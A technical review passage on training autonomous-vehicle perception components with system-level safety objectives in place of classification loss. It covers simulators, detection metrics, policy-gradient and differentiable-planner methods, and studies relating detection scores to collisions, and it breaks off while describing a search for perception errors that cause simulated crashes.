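# Training perception components with system-level safety objectives instead of classification loss

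## How perception components are trained and how their errors reach the vehicle

A perception component is the part of an autonomous car, aircraft or robot that turns sensor data into a description of its surroundings, such as a list of the objects in a camera image. Engineers usually train it separately from the parts that choose the machine's movements, using labelled examples and a classification loss, which penalizes it for assigning low probability to the correct label. A system-level safety objective is instead based on what the whole machine does, such as whether it avoids collisions. A few research groups have trained or fine-tuned perception components on such objectives, mostly in simulators.

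Perception errors of similar size can have very different consequences. *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (Corso, Katz and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of aircraft that must detect and avoid each other. Some errors carry almost no risk and others can end in catastrophe, but ordinary training penalizes them all alike.

### One camera frame through a driving system

The common industrial design for a self-driving car is a modular pipeline, a chain of separately built parts. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, lists five parts: sensing, perception, prediction of what other road users will do, planning and control. Each part passes fairly little information to the next. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) gives bounding boxes and trajectories as the typical interfaces.

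Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017), in *CARLA*, built a simple driving pipeline. A neural network sorts every pixel of a camera image into one of five categories: road, sidewalk, lane marking, dynamic object, or miscellaneous static things. The researchers trained this network on 2,500 labelled images and a second one, which recognises intersections, on 500. A rule-based planner reads the results, picks one of five modes, including "road-following" and "hazard-stop", and produces waypoints, which are positions the car should reach in the next moments. A controller converts the waypoints into steering, throttle and brake commands using a standard feedback formula. The car moves, and the camera takes the next image from a slightly different place. The planner had no detailed map, so it depended entirely on the perception component for the layout of the road. Many later systems have such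 maps and rely less on perception, but they still need it to detect pedestrians, which the maps don't show.

Corso and colleagues write the same loop in symbols. The world is in a state s, the sensors produce an observation o, the perception component f produces an estimate ŝ = f(o), and the controller g computes a command u = g(ŝ), which leads to the next state. A perception error can therefore affect the vehicle only by changing the controller's command.

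For example, a car may be travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) with a pedestrian 12.5 metres ahead in its lane and another car parked on the far side of the road. The controller follows a rule from *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Lane and colleagues, 2024). The rule applies only to objects ahead in the same lane. The controller calculates the highest speed from which the car could stop in time at a comfortable braking rate. For a pedestrian at distance d and a braking rate a, that speed is √(2ad). With a braking rate of 4 m/s² (chosen for illustration, like the distances), the limit is √(2 × 4 × 12.5) = 10 metres per second. The car is exactly at the limit, so the controller brakes at 4 m/s².

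If the detector misses the pedestrian, the controller's list of relevant objects is empty, so the controller follows its rule for an empty lane and accelerates toward the speed limit. Missing the parked car instead would not change the command, because the controller ignores objects outside the lane.

A single missed frame does not necessarily cause a collision. Fan and colleagues run their simulation in steps of 0.1 seconds. If the car accelerates at 3 m/s² for one step and the detector then finds the pedestrian, stopping before reaching the pedestrian takes about 4.6 m/s² of braking, which is firm but feasible. After five missed frames in a row, it takes about 9.3 m/s², roughly the limit for tyres on a dry road. A false detection can also be dangerous because it makes the car brake unnecessarily, perhaps with another vehicle close behind.

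The error on the parked car is harmless only with this controller and this route. If the vehicle were about to turn across the road into the driveway behind the parked car, that error might well become the dangerous one and the other error the harmless one. The danger of an error therefore depends on more than the object's class, or even the whole image.

### What a detector outputs, and the loss that trains it

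Object detectors are the most common perception components in this research. For each object, a detector reports a box (four numbers giving a rectangle in the image), a class such as "pedestrian" or "car", and a confidence between 0 and 1. Kapse notes that a typical detector passes on the box and the label but not the surrounding scene. The planner therefore has to determine whether a pedestrian is in the lane.

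The training loss usually has two terms, one penalising wrong classes and the other badly placed boxes, with a constant that sets the balance between them (Terven, Cordova-Esparza and colleagues, *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning*, a 2023 review updated in 2025). The class term is usually some form of cross-entropy. If the network gives the correct label a probability p, the cross-entropy is −ln(p). This is small for a confident correct answer (0.105 at p = 0.9) and large for a confident wrong one (2.303 at p = 0.1).

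Suppose two detectors process the scene with the pedestrian and the parked car. Each entry below shows the probability a detector assigns to the correct label, followed by the resulting loss.

| | Pedestrian in the lane | Parked car across the road | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.9 → 0.105 | 0.1 → 2.303 | 2.408 |
| Detector B | 0.1 → 2.303 | 0.9 → 0.105 | 2.408 |

The totals are identical, but if the system keeps only detections with a confidence above 0.5, a car with detector A brakes and a car with detector B speeds up.

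Well-known refinements of cross-entropy do not remove the tie. Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, studied detectors that score about 100,000 candidate locations per image, nearly all of them background. The small losses on easy background add up and outweigh the losses on the few real objects. Their focal loss multiplies cross-entropy by (1 − p)^γ, and γ = 2 worked best. At that setting, an example already at p = 0.9 contributes a hundredth of its former loss. Focal loss is still a standard choice in the updated review by Terven and colleagues. But it weights examples by how hard they are for the network, so in the table it would reduce the 2.303 for a missed pedestrian and the 2.303 for a missed parked car to the same 1.865.

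### Overlap, error types and mean average precision

A predicted box almost never matches the labelled one exactly, so a detector's score depends on a rule for what counts as close enough. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If a pedestrian's labelled box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, a predicted box of the same size shifted 10 pixels to the right shares 3,000 pixels with it. Together the boxes cover 5,000 pixels, so the IoU is 0.6, which passes the common threshold of 0.5 but fails the stricter 0.75. Lin and colleagues also use IoU in training, to decide which candidate locations to label as an object and which to label as background.

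A prediction that meets the IoU threshold and has the right class is a true positive. A prediction that matches no labelled object, or duplicates an earlier match, is a false positive. A labelled object that no prediction matches is a false negative. If the predicted box in the example shifts by 20 pixels, the IoU falls to 0.33 and the result counts as two errors, a false positive beside the pedestrian and a false negative on the pedestrian, even though most planners would brake the same way.

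Precision is the share of predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects found. Lowering the confidence threshold generally raises recall but lowers precision. Average precision summarizes this trade-off in one number per class. To compute it, evaluators rank the predictions by confidence, calculate precision and recall at each point down the list, and average the precision over evenly spaced levels of recall. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of that number over all classes. The version for COCO, a widely used image dataset with 80 object classes, also averages over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95.

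A missed pedestrian and a missed parked car each count as one false negative. Any difference in their effect on mAP comes from how many pedestrians and cars the test set contains. In a test set with 100 pedestrians and 1,000 cars, one missed pedestrian lowers recall for pedestrians by one percentage point, while one missed car lowers recall for cars by 0.1 points. A pedestrian on a distant pavement counts as much as one in front of the bumper. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), describes detection metrics as only weakly related to planning.

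### Open loop and closed loop

An open-loop test runs on recorded data, so the machine's output does not affect the data it receives next. In a closed-loop test or training run, the machine's actions change what it senses next.

Suppose a human driver braked for the pedestrian in the example while the car's cameras recorded. If a detector run on that recording misses the pedestrian in one frame, the next frame still comes from a car that is slowing down, because the human saw the pedestrian. The detector's errors cannot compound because they don't affect later frames. In closed loop, the detector's output affects the car's motion, so after the same miss the next frame comes from a car that has sped up and is closer to the pedestrian than in any recorded image, and errors compound.

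Open-loop tests are popular because they are easy to run and repeat. In these tests, planners are usually scored by the distance between the planned path and the path the human drove. Guan and colleagues consider this weak evidence of safety, because a model can match the human path and still be unable to recover from its own small deviations, while a path safer than the human's scores worse. They also cite work showing that some models do well on such tests by relying heavily on the car's own motion data and making little use of the cameras. Some newer benchmarks fall between open-loop and closed-loop testing. NAVSIM, for example, scores a planned path for safety and progress against recorded real traffic that does not react to the car.

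### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

A safety objective defined on the vehicle's behaviour provides outcomes to train from but no correct label for each image. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains from outcomes. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) follows the standard account, in which an agent observes a state, chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The policy is the rule, here a neural network, that maps states to actions or to probabilities of actions. The reward is a number, and training adjusts the policy to make it large. A penalty is a negative reward. A rollout is one simulated run from a starting situation to its end.

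The return is the sum of the rewards over a rollout, usually with later rewards scaled down by a discount factor γ for each step (unrelated to the γ in focal loss). If a collision carries a penalty of 100 and happens twelve steps after the detector first missed the pedestrian, the penalty contributes −89 to the return from that first miss with γ = 0.99, but only −28 with γ = 0.9. In both cases, the penalty comes only at the collision and doesn't identify its cause. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier outputs, or which component, caused the collision.

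Fan and colleagues treat the image as the state and the detector's boxes and labels as the action, whereas in most driving research the action is a steering or throttle command. The controller and the simulated street together form the environment. A detector that outputs probabilities is a policy in this sense, and a policy-gradient method can improve it from rewards alone by making sampled outputs that led to high reward more likely.

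### The CARLA simulator

Training a detector through real collisions would endanger people, so most closed-loop work takes place in simulators. One of the most widely used is CARLA, released as open-source software by Dosovitskiy and colleagues in 2017. It renders streets with traffic, pedestrians and changing weather, simulates the vehicle's physics, and sends sensor readings to the driving program. It also reports collisions and the exact position and bounding box of every moving object, so researchers can compute a safety score from the true state of the simulated world rather than from the detector's estimate of it.

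CARLA's first release had two small towns, with 2.9 and 1.4 kilometres of road, and its only real sensor was a colour camera. Delavari and colleagues list lidar (laser ranging), radar and satellite positioning among the sensors available by 2025, and they reviewed around 100 peer-reviewed papers on reinforcement learning in CARLA. *CARLA 0.10.0 Release with Unreal Engine 5.5!* (MattRoweEAIF, 2024) announced a move to a newer game engine for more realistic camera images. The version on the older engine is still being developed, and *CARLA 0.9.16 Release* (MattRoweEAIF, 2025) added a tool that restyles its output from text prompts, for instance with different weather or architecture.

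The 2017 paper also describes an early driving agent that learned from reward alone. The reward rose with speed and progress toward the goal, and fell with collision damage, overlap with the sidewalk and overlap with the opposite lane. Training took 10 million simulation steps, or about 12 days of non-stop driving, which the researchers considered little for this method. Learning from outcomes requires a lot of experience, and each step in a realistic simulator takes computing time.

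### Four routes to a safety objective

Researchers have incorporated safety into the training of perception components in four main ways, which differ in how much of the vehicle the training includes.

- Weight the existing loss by danger. The detector still learns from labelled images, but an error on the pedestrian in the lane counts for more than an error on the parked car. Terven and colleagues describe the simplest form, in which each class has a weight that can reflect the cost of getting it wrong. Class weights alone cannot distinguish a pedestrian in the lane from one on the far pavement, so the weight has to depend on the situation as well.
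- Add a risk computed in advance. Corso and colleagues first calculate, for a given controller, how dangerous each possible perception error would be in each state. They then add that risk, times a constant, to the ordinary loss. This calls for a model of how the vehicle moves and a state simple enough to tabulate, but no simulator has to run while the network trains.
- Fine-tune on rewards from rollouts. The detector drives a simulated vehicle through an unchanged planner and controller, and the outcome becomes its reward. Fan and colleagues took this route. Its attraction is that the controller can be any program at all, including a hand-written one full of if-then rules, since the method needs only the score at the end.
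- Train perception and control as one network. If every part is differentiable, meaning that one can calculate how a small change in any internal number would change the final plan, then an error in the plan can correct the perception layers directly. Guan and colleagues treat UniAD, which organises detection, tracking, mapping and prediction around the final plan, as the turning point for this approach. Fan and colleagues objected in 2024 that differentiable controllers did not yet match good hand-crafted ones on complex tasks.

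## Theory: how a safety objective differs from a classification loss

Let θ stand for the weights of a perception network, the numbers that training adjusts. Let p_θ(y | o) be the probability the network gives to a description y of the scene when the sensors produce the observation o. Ordinary training looks for the weights with the lowest expected label error:

L(θ) = E[ −ln p_θ(y | o) ], with (o, y) drawn from a labelled dataset D

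Training on a safety objective looks for the weights with the lowest expected cost over rollouts:

J(θ) = E[ C(τ) ], with τ drawn from P_θ

Here τ is a rollout and C(τ) is its cost, for example 100 for a collision plus 1 for each needless stop. P_θ is the distribution of rollouts when the vehicle drives with weights θ.

The two objectives also differ in their data. D stays fixed during training, but P_θ changes with the weights because rollouts are closed-loop. If a detector misses distant pedestrians, its rollouts will contain more pedestrians at close range than D does.

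### Where the two objectives agree

A perfect perception component makes no label errors, and it also reaches the lowest possible J if the controller is safe whenever it receives correct labels. Fan and colleagues assume such a controller and prove that theirs follows all its safety rules under certain conditions, one of which is that the objects ahead in the lane stay the same from one time step to the next. A pedestrian stepping off the kerb violates this condition, so the controller may break a safety rule even with a perfect detector.

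Fan and colleagues' assumption covers only perfect perception, so it does not support their further inference that safety improves as perception improves. A detector can get better at parked cars and slightly worse at pedestrians in the lane, which lowers L and raises J. A detector that mistakes every van for a truck has a high L, but J may be unaffected if the controller brakes the same way for both.

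Operations researchers study the same split under the name decision-focused learning. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, consider programs that predict the cost of each option and then choose the cheapest, such as a route planner working from predicted travel times. They score a prediction by its regret, the extra cost of the decision it leads to:

regret = c·w(ĉ) − c·w(c)

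Here c is the vector of true costs, ĉ is the predicted vector, and w(·) is the decision the optimizer makes for a given set of costs. Suppose two roads take 10 and 12 minutes. If the predictions are 11.5 and 11 minutes, both are close, but the optimizer chooses the slower road and the regret is 2 minutes. If the predictions are 0 and 30 minutes, both are far off, but the regret is zero because the optimizer still chooses the faster road.

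Elmachtoub and Grigas also prove that predicting the average costs minimizes expected regret if the model can represent any relationship, the data distribution is fully known, and those averages have a single best decision. In that case, ordinary least-squares regression finds exactly those averages. A decision-based loss can therefore help only when the model is too simple or there is too little data.

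Their simulations fit this. They generated travel times on a grid of 40 road segments and trained linear models to predict them, repeating each setting 50 times. When the true relationship was linear or nearly so, the decision-based loss and least squares did about equally well, with least squares slightly ahead on noisy data. When the relationship curved too strongly for a linear model, the decision-based loss generally did better. Random forests, a more flexible method, caught up with the decision-based loss at 5,000 training examples.

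Regret is hard to train on because most small changes in a prediction leave the decision unchanged, while a few flip it, so the loss is flat with sudden jumps. Elmachtoub and Grigas train on a smoother upper bound. Researchers are still studying how such substitutes behave. *Managing Solution Stability in Decision-Focused Learning with Cost Regularization* (2026) shows that when predictions are much larger than the true costs, the training signal degenerates into copying the known best decision. *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (2026) extends the approach to robust optimization, which guards against errors in the predicted costs. All of this work covers single decisions with costs that add up linearly. In driving, each decision changes the next observation, so the theorem is only a guide.

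### Could the planner weigh the costs itself?

The most serious objection to retraining perception is that it may be unnecessary. When a calibrated detector reports a 5 percent chance of a pedestrian, a pedestrian is present in 5 percent of cases. A planner that receives calibrated probabilities can account for the consequences of errors without any change to the network.

Suppose the penalty is 100 for missing a pedestrian, 1 for a needless stop, and 0 for braking for a real pedestrian. If the probability of a pedestrian is p, the expected penalty is 100p for driving on and 1 − p for braking. Braking has the lower expected penalty when 100p > 1 − p, or p > 1/101, about 1 percent. At p = 0.05, the expected penalty is 5 for driving on and 0.95 for braking, but a system that ignores every detection below 0.5 drives on. Lowering the cut-off to 1 percent fixes this with a one-line code change.

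Cross-entropy suits this arrangement, because its expected value is lowest when the network reports the true probability. Reweighting it gains nothing here. If engineers multiply the loss on real pedestrians by 100, the best output for a case with true probability p becomes

q = 100p / (100p + 1 − p)

This exceeds 0.5 exactly when p exceeds 1/101, so the reweighted network with the old cut-off brakes in the same cases as the original network with the new one. But the reweighted network's outputs are no longer probabilities, since it outputs 84 percent when the true probability is 5 percent. The argument also holds when sensors are poor. If fog leaves only a 5 percent chance that a dim shape is a pedestrian, no training loss can extract more information from that image.

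The objection fails if the decision does not use the probabilities. Many systems pass on hard labels, which list objects without any uncertainty. The controller of Fan and colleagues does receive probabilities, but its formula for the acceleration command does not use them. With hard labels, the poor image makes an error unavoidable. Cross-entropy with a 0.5 cut-off leads to a miss, while a safety objective leads to a needless stop. Retraining can help such a system, but lowering the cut-off might help as much, so a fair test of retraining should compare the two.

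Limited capacity is a better argument for retraining, because a calibrated detector can still be uninformative. A small network might be able to learn to detect pedestrians in the lane or on the far pavement, but not both. Suppose each location has a pedestrian in 10 percent of images. Network A assigns probability 1 to the correct answer for the lane and always outputs 10 percent for the pavement. Network B does the opposite. Both are calibrated, and both have a cross-entropy of zero for one location and 0.325 for the other, so L is the same for both.

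With network A, the planner makes no mistakes. With network B, the estimated probability of a pedestrian in the lane is 10 percent for every image. This is above the 1 percent limit, so the planner always brakes. The braking is unnecessary nine times out of ten, which gives an average penalty of 0.9 per image. No planner can recover information that the network did not learn to extract. Network A would score better under a safety objective, and also under a loss that gives more weight to pedestrians in the lane.

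A detector calibrated on the training data D may also be overconfident in situations outside that data that its own errors create. The simplest remedy is to collect images from rollouts, label them and continue training with ordinary cross-entropy. This changes only the data. An experiment that also changes the objective cannot show which change helped.

Retraining on a safety objective therefore adds nothing when the network already outputs the right probabilities and the planner combines them with the right costs. The second condition is hard to meet because the cost of driving on for another tenth of a second depends on speed, distance and what the sensors will detect next, and few planners calculate it in full.

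### Evidence that accuracy and control come apart

*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) measured the gap in a simpler setting. Networks learned to predict how a simulated machine would move, and a controller used those predictions to choose actions. Training maximized the likelihood of the observed next state, while the controller maximized reward. The experiments used 1,000 trained models for balancing a pole on a cart and 2,400 for a running robot. Models with higher likelihood on data from expert runs tended to earn more reward, but likelihood on data covering the whole range of states had no clear relationship to reward.

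They then took one model of the cart and searched for changes that would lower its reward without lowering its likelihood. Adjusting only the last layer, about 1 percent of the parameters, cut the reward from 176 to 98 while the likelihood rose slightly. This was a deliberate attack, so it shows that an accurate model can control poorly, but not that ordinary training often produces such models. To fix this, they gave more weight to data near the best known trajectory. That helped when training data were scarce, but it requires knowing that trajectory in advance.

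*A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) surveys proposed solutions to objective mismatch. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) still describes objective mismatch as unsolved and names sparse rewards as one cause, since the training data then contains few examples of the events that matter.

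*Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving* (McAllister, Wulfe and colleagues, 2022) tests the idea on pedestrians in CARLA. A network predicts where each pedestrian will walk. During training, the method replaces one pedestrian's true path with a sampled prediction, reruns the planner, and measures how much the car's command changes. The larger the change, the more weight that pedestrian gets in the loss. The planner can contain any logic because the method uses only its output.

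In 100 test episodes, the ordinary loss led to 11 collisions and the best weighted version led to 1. The average prediction error did not improve (2.09 metres with the ordinary loss, 2.14 with the weighted one). Small differences in collision counts mean little, since even a predictor that sampled from the simulator's true pedestrian behaviour had 2 collisions, but the difference between 11 and 1 is unlikely to be due to chance. The experiment covered only one kind of road, and the network received pedestrian positions instead of camera images.

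### The policy gradient

Minimizing J directly is harder than weighting a loss, because a planner full of if-then rules has no useful derivative and most simulators provide none. The policy gradient gets around this. Let R(τ) = −C(τ) be the reward of a rollout, so that the expected reward is the sum of P_θ(τ)R(τ) over all possible rollouts. With the symbols used earlier, where ŝ is the perception output and g the controller, the probability of a rollout is a product:

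P_θ(τ) = p(s₀) × ∏ₜ p(oₜ | sₜ) × p_θ(ŝₜ | oₜ) × p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, g(ŝₜ))

The log-derivative trick is the identity ∇P = P ∇ln P, where ∇ means the derivative with respect to θ. Applying it to the expected reward gives

∇E[R] = E[ R(τ) ∇ln P_θ(τ) ]

The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the perception terms contain θ. The derivatives of all the other terms are zero, which leaves

∇E[R] = E[ R(τ) Σₜ ∇ln p_θ(ŝₜ | oₜ) ]

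The controller and the simulator now matter only through the number R(τ), so neither needs a derivative.

Suppose a detector reports a pedestrian with probability p = 0.1, computed from a score z with the logistic function. The reward is −100 for a miss and zero for a correct report. The expected reward is −100(1 − p), and its derivative with respect to z is 100p(1 − p) = 9, so training should raise z. The detector misses in 90 percent of rollouts, and for each of these the formula gives −100 × (−0.1) = 10. In the other 10 percent the reward is zero, so the formula gives zero. The average is 9, which matches the derivative. Differentiating directly through a planner with a 0.5 cut-off gives zero instead, because moving p from 0.10 to 0.11 does not change the command.

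With this method, the detector must sometimes produce outputs it assigns low probability during training, because an output it never produces can't be rewarded. Fan and colleagues therefore sample each part of the output at random according to its probability, instead of choosing the most likely value as a detector normally would. In *Tuning computer vision models with task rewards*, Pinto, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2023) write that training detectors from scratch this way is most likely infeasible, because there are too many possible outputs and too few of them receive any reward. They train on labels first and on rewards afterwards.

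Pinto and colleagues showed that the second stage can work on a real detector. They rewarded the detector for each object it found in an image and penalized duplicates. After 100,000 training steps, average recall on COCO rose from 54.4 to 68.4 percent. The experiment involved no vehicle, and each image had its own immediate reward. In 2024, Fan and colleagues adapted the method to driving, with rewards that depend on the rest of the rollout.

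### Differentiating through the planner

Engineers don't need random outputs if they can rewrite the planner so that it has useful derivatives. *DiffStack* (Karkus, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2022) does this for a planner and controller downstream of a network that predicts the motion of other vehicles. The planner scores candidate paths and picks the one with the lowest score. For training, *DiffStack* replaces that choice with probabilities proportional to exp(−βC), where C is a path's score and β is a constant, so a small change in a prediction slightly changes the probability of each path. The controller then refines the chosen path by repeatedly solving an approximate optimization problem. The derivative of the refined path comes from the equations that hold at the solution, and training skips cases where the solver fails to converge.

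The experiments compared several ways of training the same prediction network on nuScenes, a dataset of 1,000 recorded drives. The hindsight cost in the table evaluates a plan against what the other vehicles actually did, relative to a plan that ignored the nearest vehicle. Costs are in hundredths, and lower is better in every column.

| Training method | Position error (m) | Negative log-likelihood | Hindsight cost |
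|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss only | 1.32 | 0.42 | −1.61 |
| Prediction loss weighted by distance | 1.34 | 1.19 | −1.68 |
| Prediction loss weighted by effect on planning cost | 1.43 | −1.06 | −1.77 |
| Planning and control losses only | 1.37 | 8.01 | −1.87 |
| All losses together | 1.27 | 0.38 | −1.86 |
| Perfect foresight | – | – | −2.25 |

Training through the planner improved the plans more than weighting did, with no significant change in position error. Without the prediction loss (fourth row), the plans were just as good, but the negative log-likelihood rose to 8.01, so the reported probabilities fitted the data badly. The planning cost ignored how spread out the predictions were, so nothing in training kept the spread realistic. A different planner that relied on those probabilities could do worse after this training.

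In closed-loop runs, where the car moved freely among replayed traffic, the total cost fell from 0.87 to −4.37. The collision part of the cost hardly changed (−8.21 before, −8.20 after). Nearly all the gain came from staying in lane and from steering and accelerating less. The car drove better by the planner's own standard, but these results are weak evidence of fewer crashes.

DiffStack starts from true object positions and has no perception component. Jahncke and Betz (2025), in *MIND-Stack*, extended the approach to sensor data. Their network estimates a small model car's position from laser scans, and a simple steering formula keeps the car on a fixed path. After ordinary training, they trained the network further to reduce the distance between the car and the path. In simulation, this distance fell by 10 to 77 percent across all six test tracks. On one of two real tracks, it fell from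 20.2 to 10.0 centimetres.

In five of the six settings, the further training included no penalty for wrong positions. The network could report a false position if that made the car steer better, so Jahncke and Betz run an unaltered copy alongside it to track the car's actual position. They also tried tuning only the two constants in the steering formula. This worked about as well as retraining the network on the track where they compared the two (22.7 and 23.3 centimetres, from 25.8), and doing both gave 20.0. The task had no obstacles, so the gains are in path-following accuracy, not collision avoidance.

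Derivatives can also pass through the simulator. Nachkov, Paudel and Van Gool (2025) train driving policies this way in *Autonomous Vehicle Controllers From End-to-End Differentiable Simulation*, and argue that methods that treat the simulator as a black box are slow and use data inefficiently. They train controllers, though, and training perception this way would also require derivatives of the camera images. Even where derivatives exist, they describe only the effects of small changes. McAllister and colleagues point out that a local derivative can be a poor measure of a prediction's importance when a larger change in the prediction would sharply change the planner's response.

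### Using a precomputed cost-to-go

The third option is to calculate the consequences of errors before training begins. Let Q(s, ŝ) be the cost-to-go, the expected future cost if the world is in state s and the controller acts on the estimate ŝ. The training loss for one image is then the average of Q over the network's possible outputs:

loss = Σ p_θ(ŝ | o) Q(s, ŝ)

In the single-detection example, Q is 100 for a miss and 0 for a report, and the derivative of the loss is again 9, computed exactly without sampling. The policy gradient estimates the same quantity less precisely because the return of one rollout is a noisy sample of the cost-to-go. Corso and colleagues use a precomputed risk of this kind for aircraft, and they can also focus on the worst outcomes by using the conditional value at risk.

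Calculating Q requires a model of the vehicle's motion, a simple state, and knowledge of which perception errors will follow. Missing a pedestrian in one frame does little harm if the detector is likely to find them in the next, but it may be fatal if the detector tends to miss the same pedestrian repeatedly. When training changes the detector, the table of Q values becomes outdated and has to be recalculated.

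### Variance and credit assignment

Policy gradient estimates are correct on average, but any single estimate can be far off. Fan and colleagues' detector outputs five values for each object's box and class. With four objects in view, a rollout of 100 steps contains 2,000 values. The basic formula weights all of them by the same return. If the car hits a pedestrian, training makes all 2,000 less likely, including the correct ones.

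The correct values recover because they also appear in good rollouts, but this takes a lot of data. Suppose each of the 2,000 values independently shifts the return by about 1 unit. The return then varies by about √2,000 ≈ 45 units, which hides the effect of any single value. Averaging over N rollouts divides this noise by √N, so reducing it to the size of one effect takes about 2,000 rollouts.

Rare events make this worse. If a collision happens once in 1,000 rollouts, estimating its rate to within 10 percent takes about 100,000 rollouts. Fan and colleagues fine-tuned their detector on 100 rollouts, in 20 rounds of 5. There is a 90 percent chance that such a collision never happens in 100 rollouts, in which case its penalty has no effect on training. Those 100 rollouts contain 10,000 images, while Pinto and colleagues, whose rewards came immediately, processed about 25 million images, 256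 in each of 100,000 steps.

Several techniques reduce the noise:

- Subtract a baseline. Taking a typical reward away from R(τ) leaves the average gradient unchanged, as long as the baseline does not depend on the sampled output. Pinto and colleagues draw two outputs for the same image and use the reward of one as the baseline for the other. In driving, the equivalent would be two rollouts from the same starting situation.
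- Count only later costs. A detection at step 60 cannot have caused a violation at step 20. Fan and colleagues score each detection on the rest of the rollout only.
- Penalize near misses. A penalty for following too closely applies far more often than one for collisions, though training then optimizes following distance, which may not track collisions perfectly.
- Start rollouts in dangerous situations. If one start in ten leads to a collision, 100 rollouts contain about ten. But training then minimizes the cost over those situations, and the car may become too cautious elsewhere unless the calculation corrects for how rare they are.

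Fan and colleagues also use the simulator's ground truth. They penalize only wrong detections, and in the update they replace each one with the correct detection. This assigns blame more precisely, but it moves the method away from the policy gradient and toward a classification loss with weights taken from rollouts. Some ambiguity remains, because a wrong box on a parked car may occur in the same rollout as the missed pedestrian that caused the crash. A bad return also doesn't show whether perception or the controller was at fault. Researchers have measured this problem by training the components separately and together.

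## Measurement studies: do detection scores predict safe driving?

In theory, a detector can score better against its labels while the car that relies on it becomes more dangerous. Several groups have measured how far detection scores and driving outcomes diverge in practice. They used either detectors or errors they constructed themselves, and recorded what the planner or the car did.

### Sixteen detectors in one simulated car

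*On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023) tests 16 lidar detectors in the same simulated car. The 16 came from eight designs, each trained for 72 hours and saved at 36 hours and at the end. The tracker, which links detections over time, the neural planner (PlanT) and the feedback controller stayed the same. The car drove 36 CARLA routes with each detector, each about 1.5 kilometres long and in dense traffic. The simulator supplied the lane and the state of the traffic lights, so the detector only had to find other road users.

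They then correlated each detection score with the number of collisions and with CARLA's Driving Score across the 16 detectors. The Driving Score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations. The table gives the absolute values of the correlations, so 1 means a perfect linear relationship and 0 means no linear relationship.

| Detection score | Correlation with collisions | Correlation with Driving Score |
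|---|---|---|
| mAP weighted by closeness to the car | 0.955 | below 0.805 |
| nuScenes detection score (NDS) | 0.907 | 0.852 |
| mAP | 0.903 | 0.805 |
| mAP weighted by accuracy of heading | 0.894 | 0.742 |
| Average displacement of the planned path | 0.770 | 0.784 |
| Displacement of the path's end point | 0.653 | 0.703 |

Half the weight in NDS goes to a version of mAP that compares box centres instead of box overlap, and the other half goes to errors in properties such as position, size, heading and speed. The last two rows are planner-centric metrics, which measure how much perception errors change the planner's output. Here the planner runs once on the true objects and once on the detected ones, and the metric is the distance between the two paths.

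These results suggest that mAP is useful for assessing safety. It accounts for about 82 percent of the variance in collisions between these detectors (0.903 squared), even though it ignores where an object is. It is also quick to compute. Scoring a detector on logged data takes about four minutes, while driving the 36 routes takes three days. Weighting by distance improved the correlation with collisions but weakened the correlation with the Driving Score. Schreier and colleagues explain that this weighting rewards defensive cars, which complete less of their route.

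Sixteen detectors is a small sample, and they are not independent because each design appears twice. If they were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation would run from about 0.74 to 0.97 for mAP and from 0.44 to 0.92 for average displacement. The half-trained versions probably also inflate the correlations, since it is easier to predict which of two detectors is safer when one is much worse. Schreier and colleagues stress that they used a single planner, and that another might depend on different properties of the detected objects. Their tracker also passed on only objects it had followed for four consecutive frames, so a false detection lasting one frame could not affect the car.

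The planner-centric metrics performed poorly in Schreier and colleagues' study, but that result covers only displacement, which ignores direction. A path that stops two metres too early counts the same as one that stops two metres too late.

*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a second set of correlations, taken from the team's earlier simulations. The correlation with collision rate was 0.699 for mAP, 0.806 for NDS and 0.925 for a score the team designed. That score combines NDS with a check on whether the predicted box covers the object as seen from the car and is no farther away than the object. The correlation for mAP was noticeably weaker than in the 2023 study. In both studies, the score with the highest correlation took the car's viewpoint into account.

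Even a perfect correlation between detection scores and safe driving across detectors would not show how one detector should distribute its errors. Suppose three detectors miss 2, 4 and 6 percent of pedestrians in the lane, and 10, 20 and 30 percent of pedestrians on the far pavement, and that only misses in the lane cause collisions. Misses on the pavement still correlate perfectly with collisions, because each detector's miss rate there is five times its rate in the lane. Halving the second detector's misses on the pavement would raise its mAP without preventing any collisions. Schreier and colleagues' result is good evidence for using mAP to choose between detectors, but their data don't include a comparison of one detector before and after fine-tuning, which changes the mix of its errors.

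*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares eight planners and finds a correlation of 0.90 between NAVSIM's overall score and closed-loop driving, but only 0.45 for the part of the score that measures collisions. Nearly all the planners were already close to the maximum on that part, and such a narrow range of scores can hide a relationship.

### Searching for errors that cause crashes

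In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) searched for errors that keep the detection score high but still make the car crash. They altered the list of true objects before it reached the tracker and planner, so no detector ran during the search. The search first hides one vehicle for an entire run. If the car crashes, the search shortens the hidden period by repeatedly halving it, until it finds roughly the shortest one that still causes a crash. It then restores some of the missing detections at random, adds small errors in position and heading, and keeps a change only if the score rises and the car still crashes.

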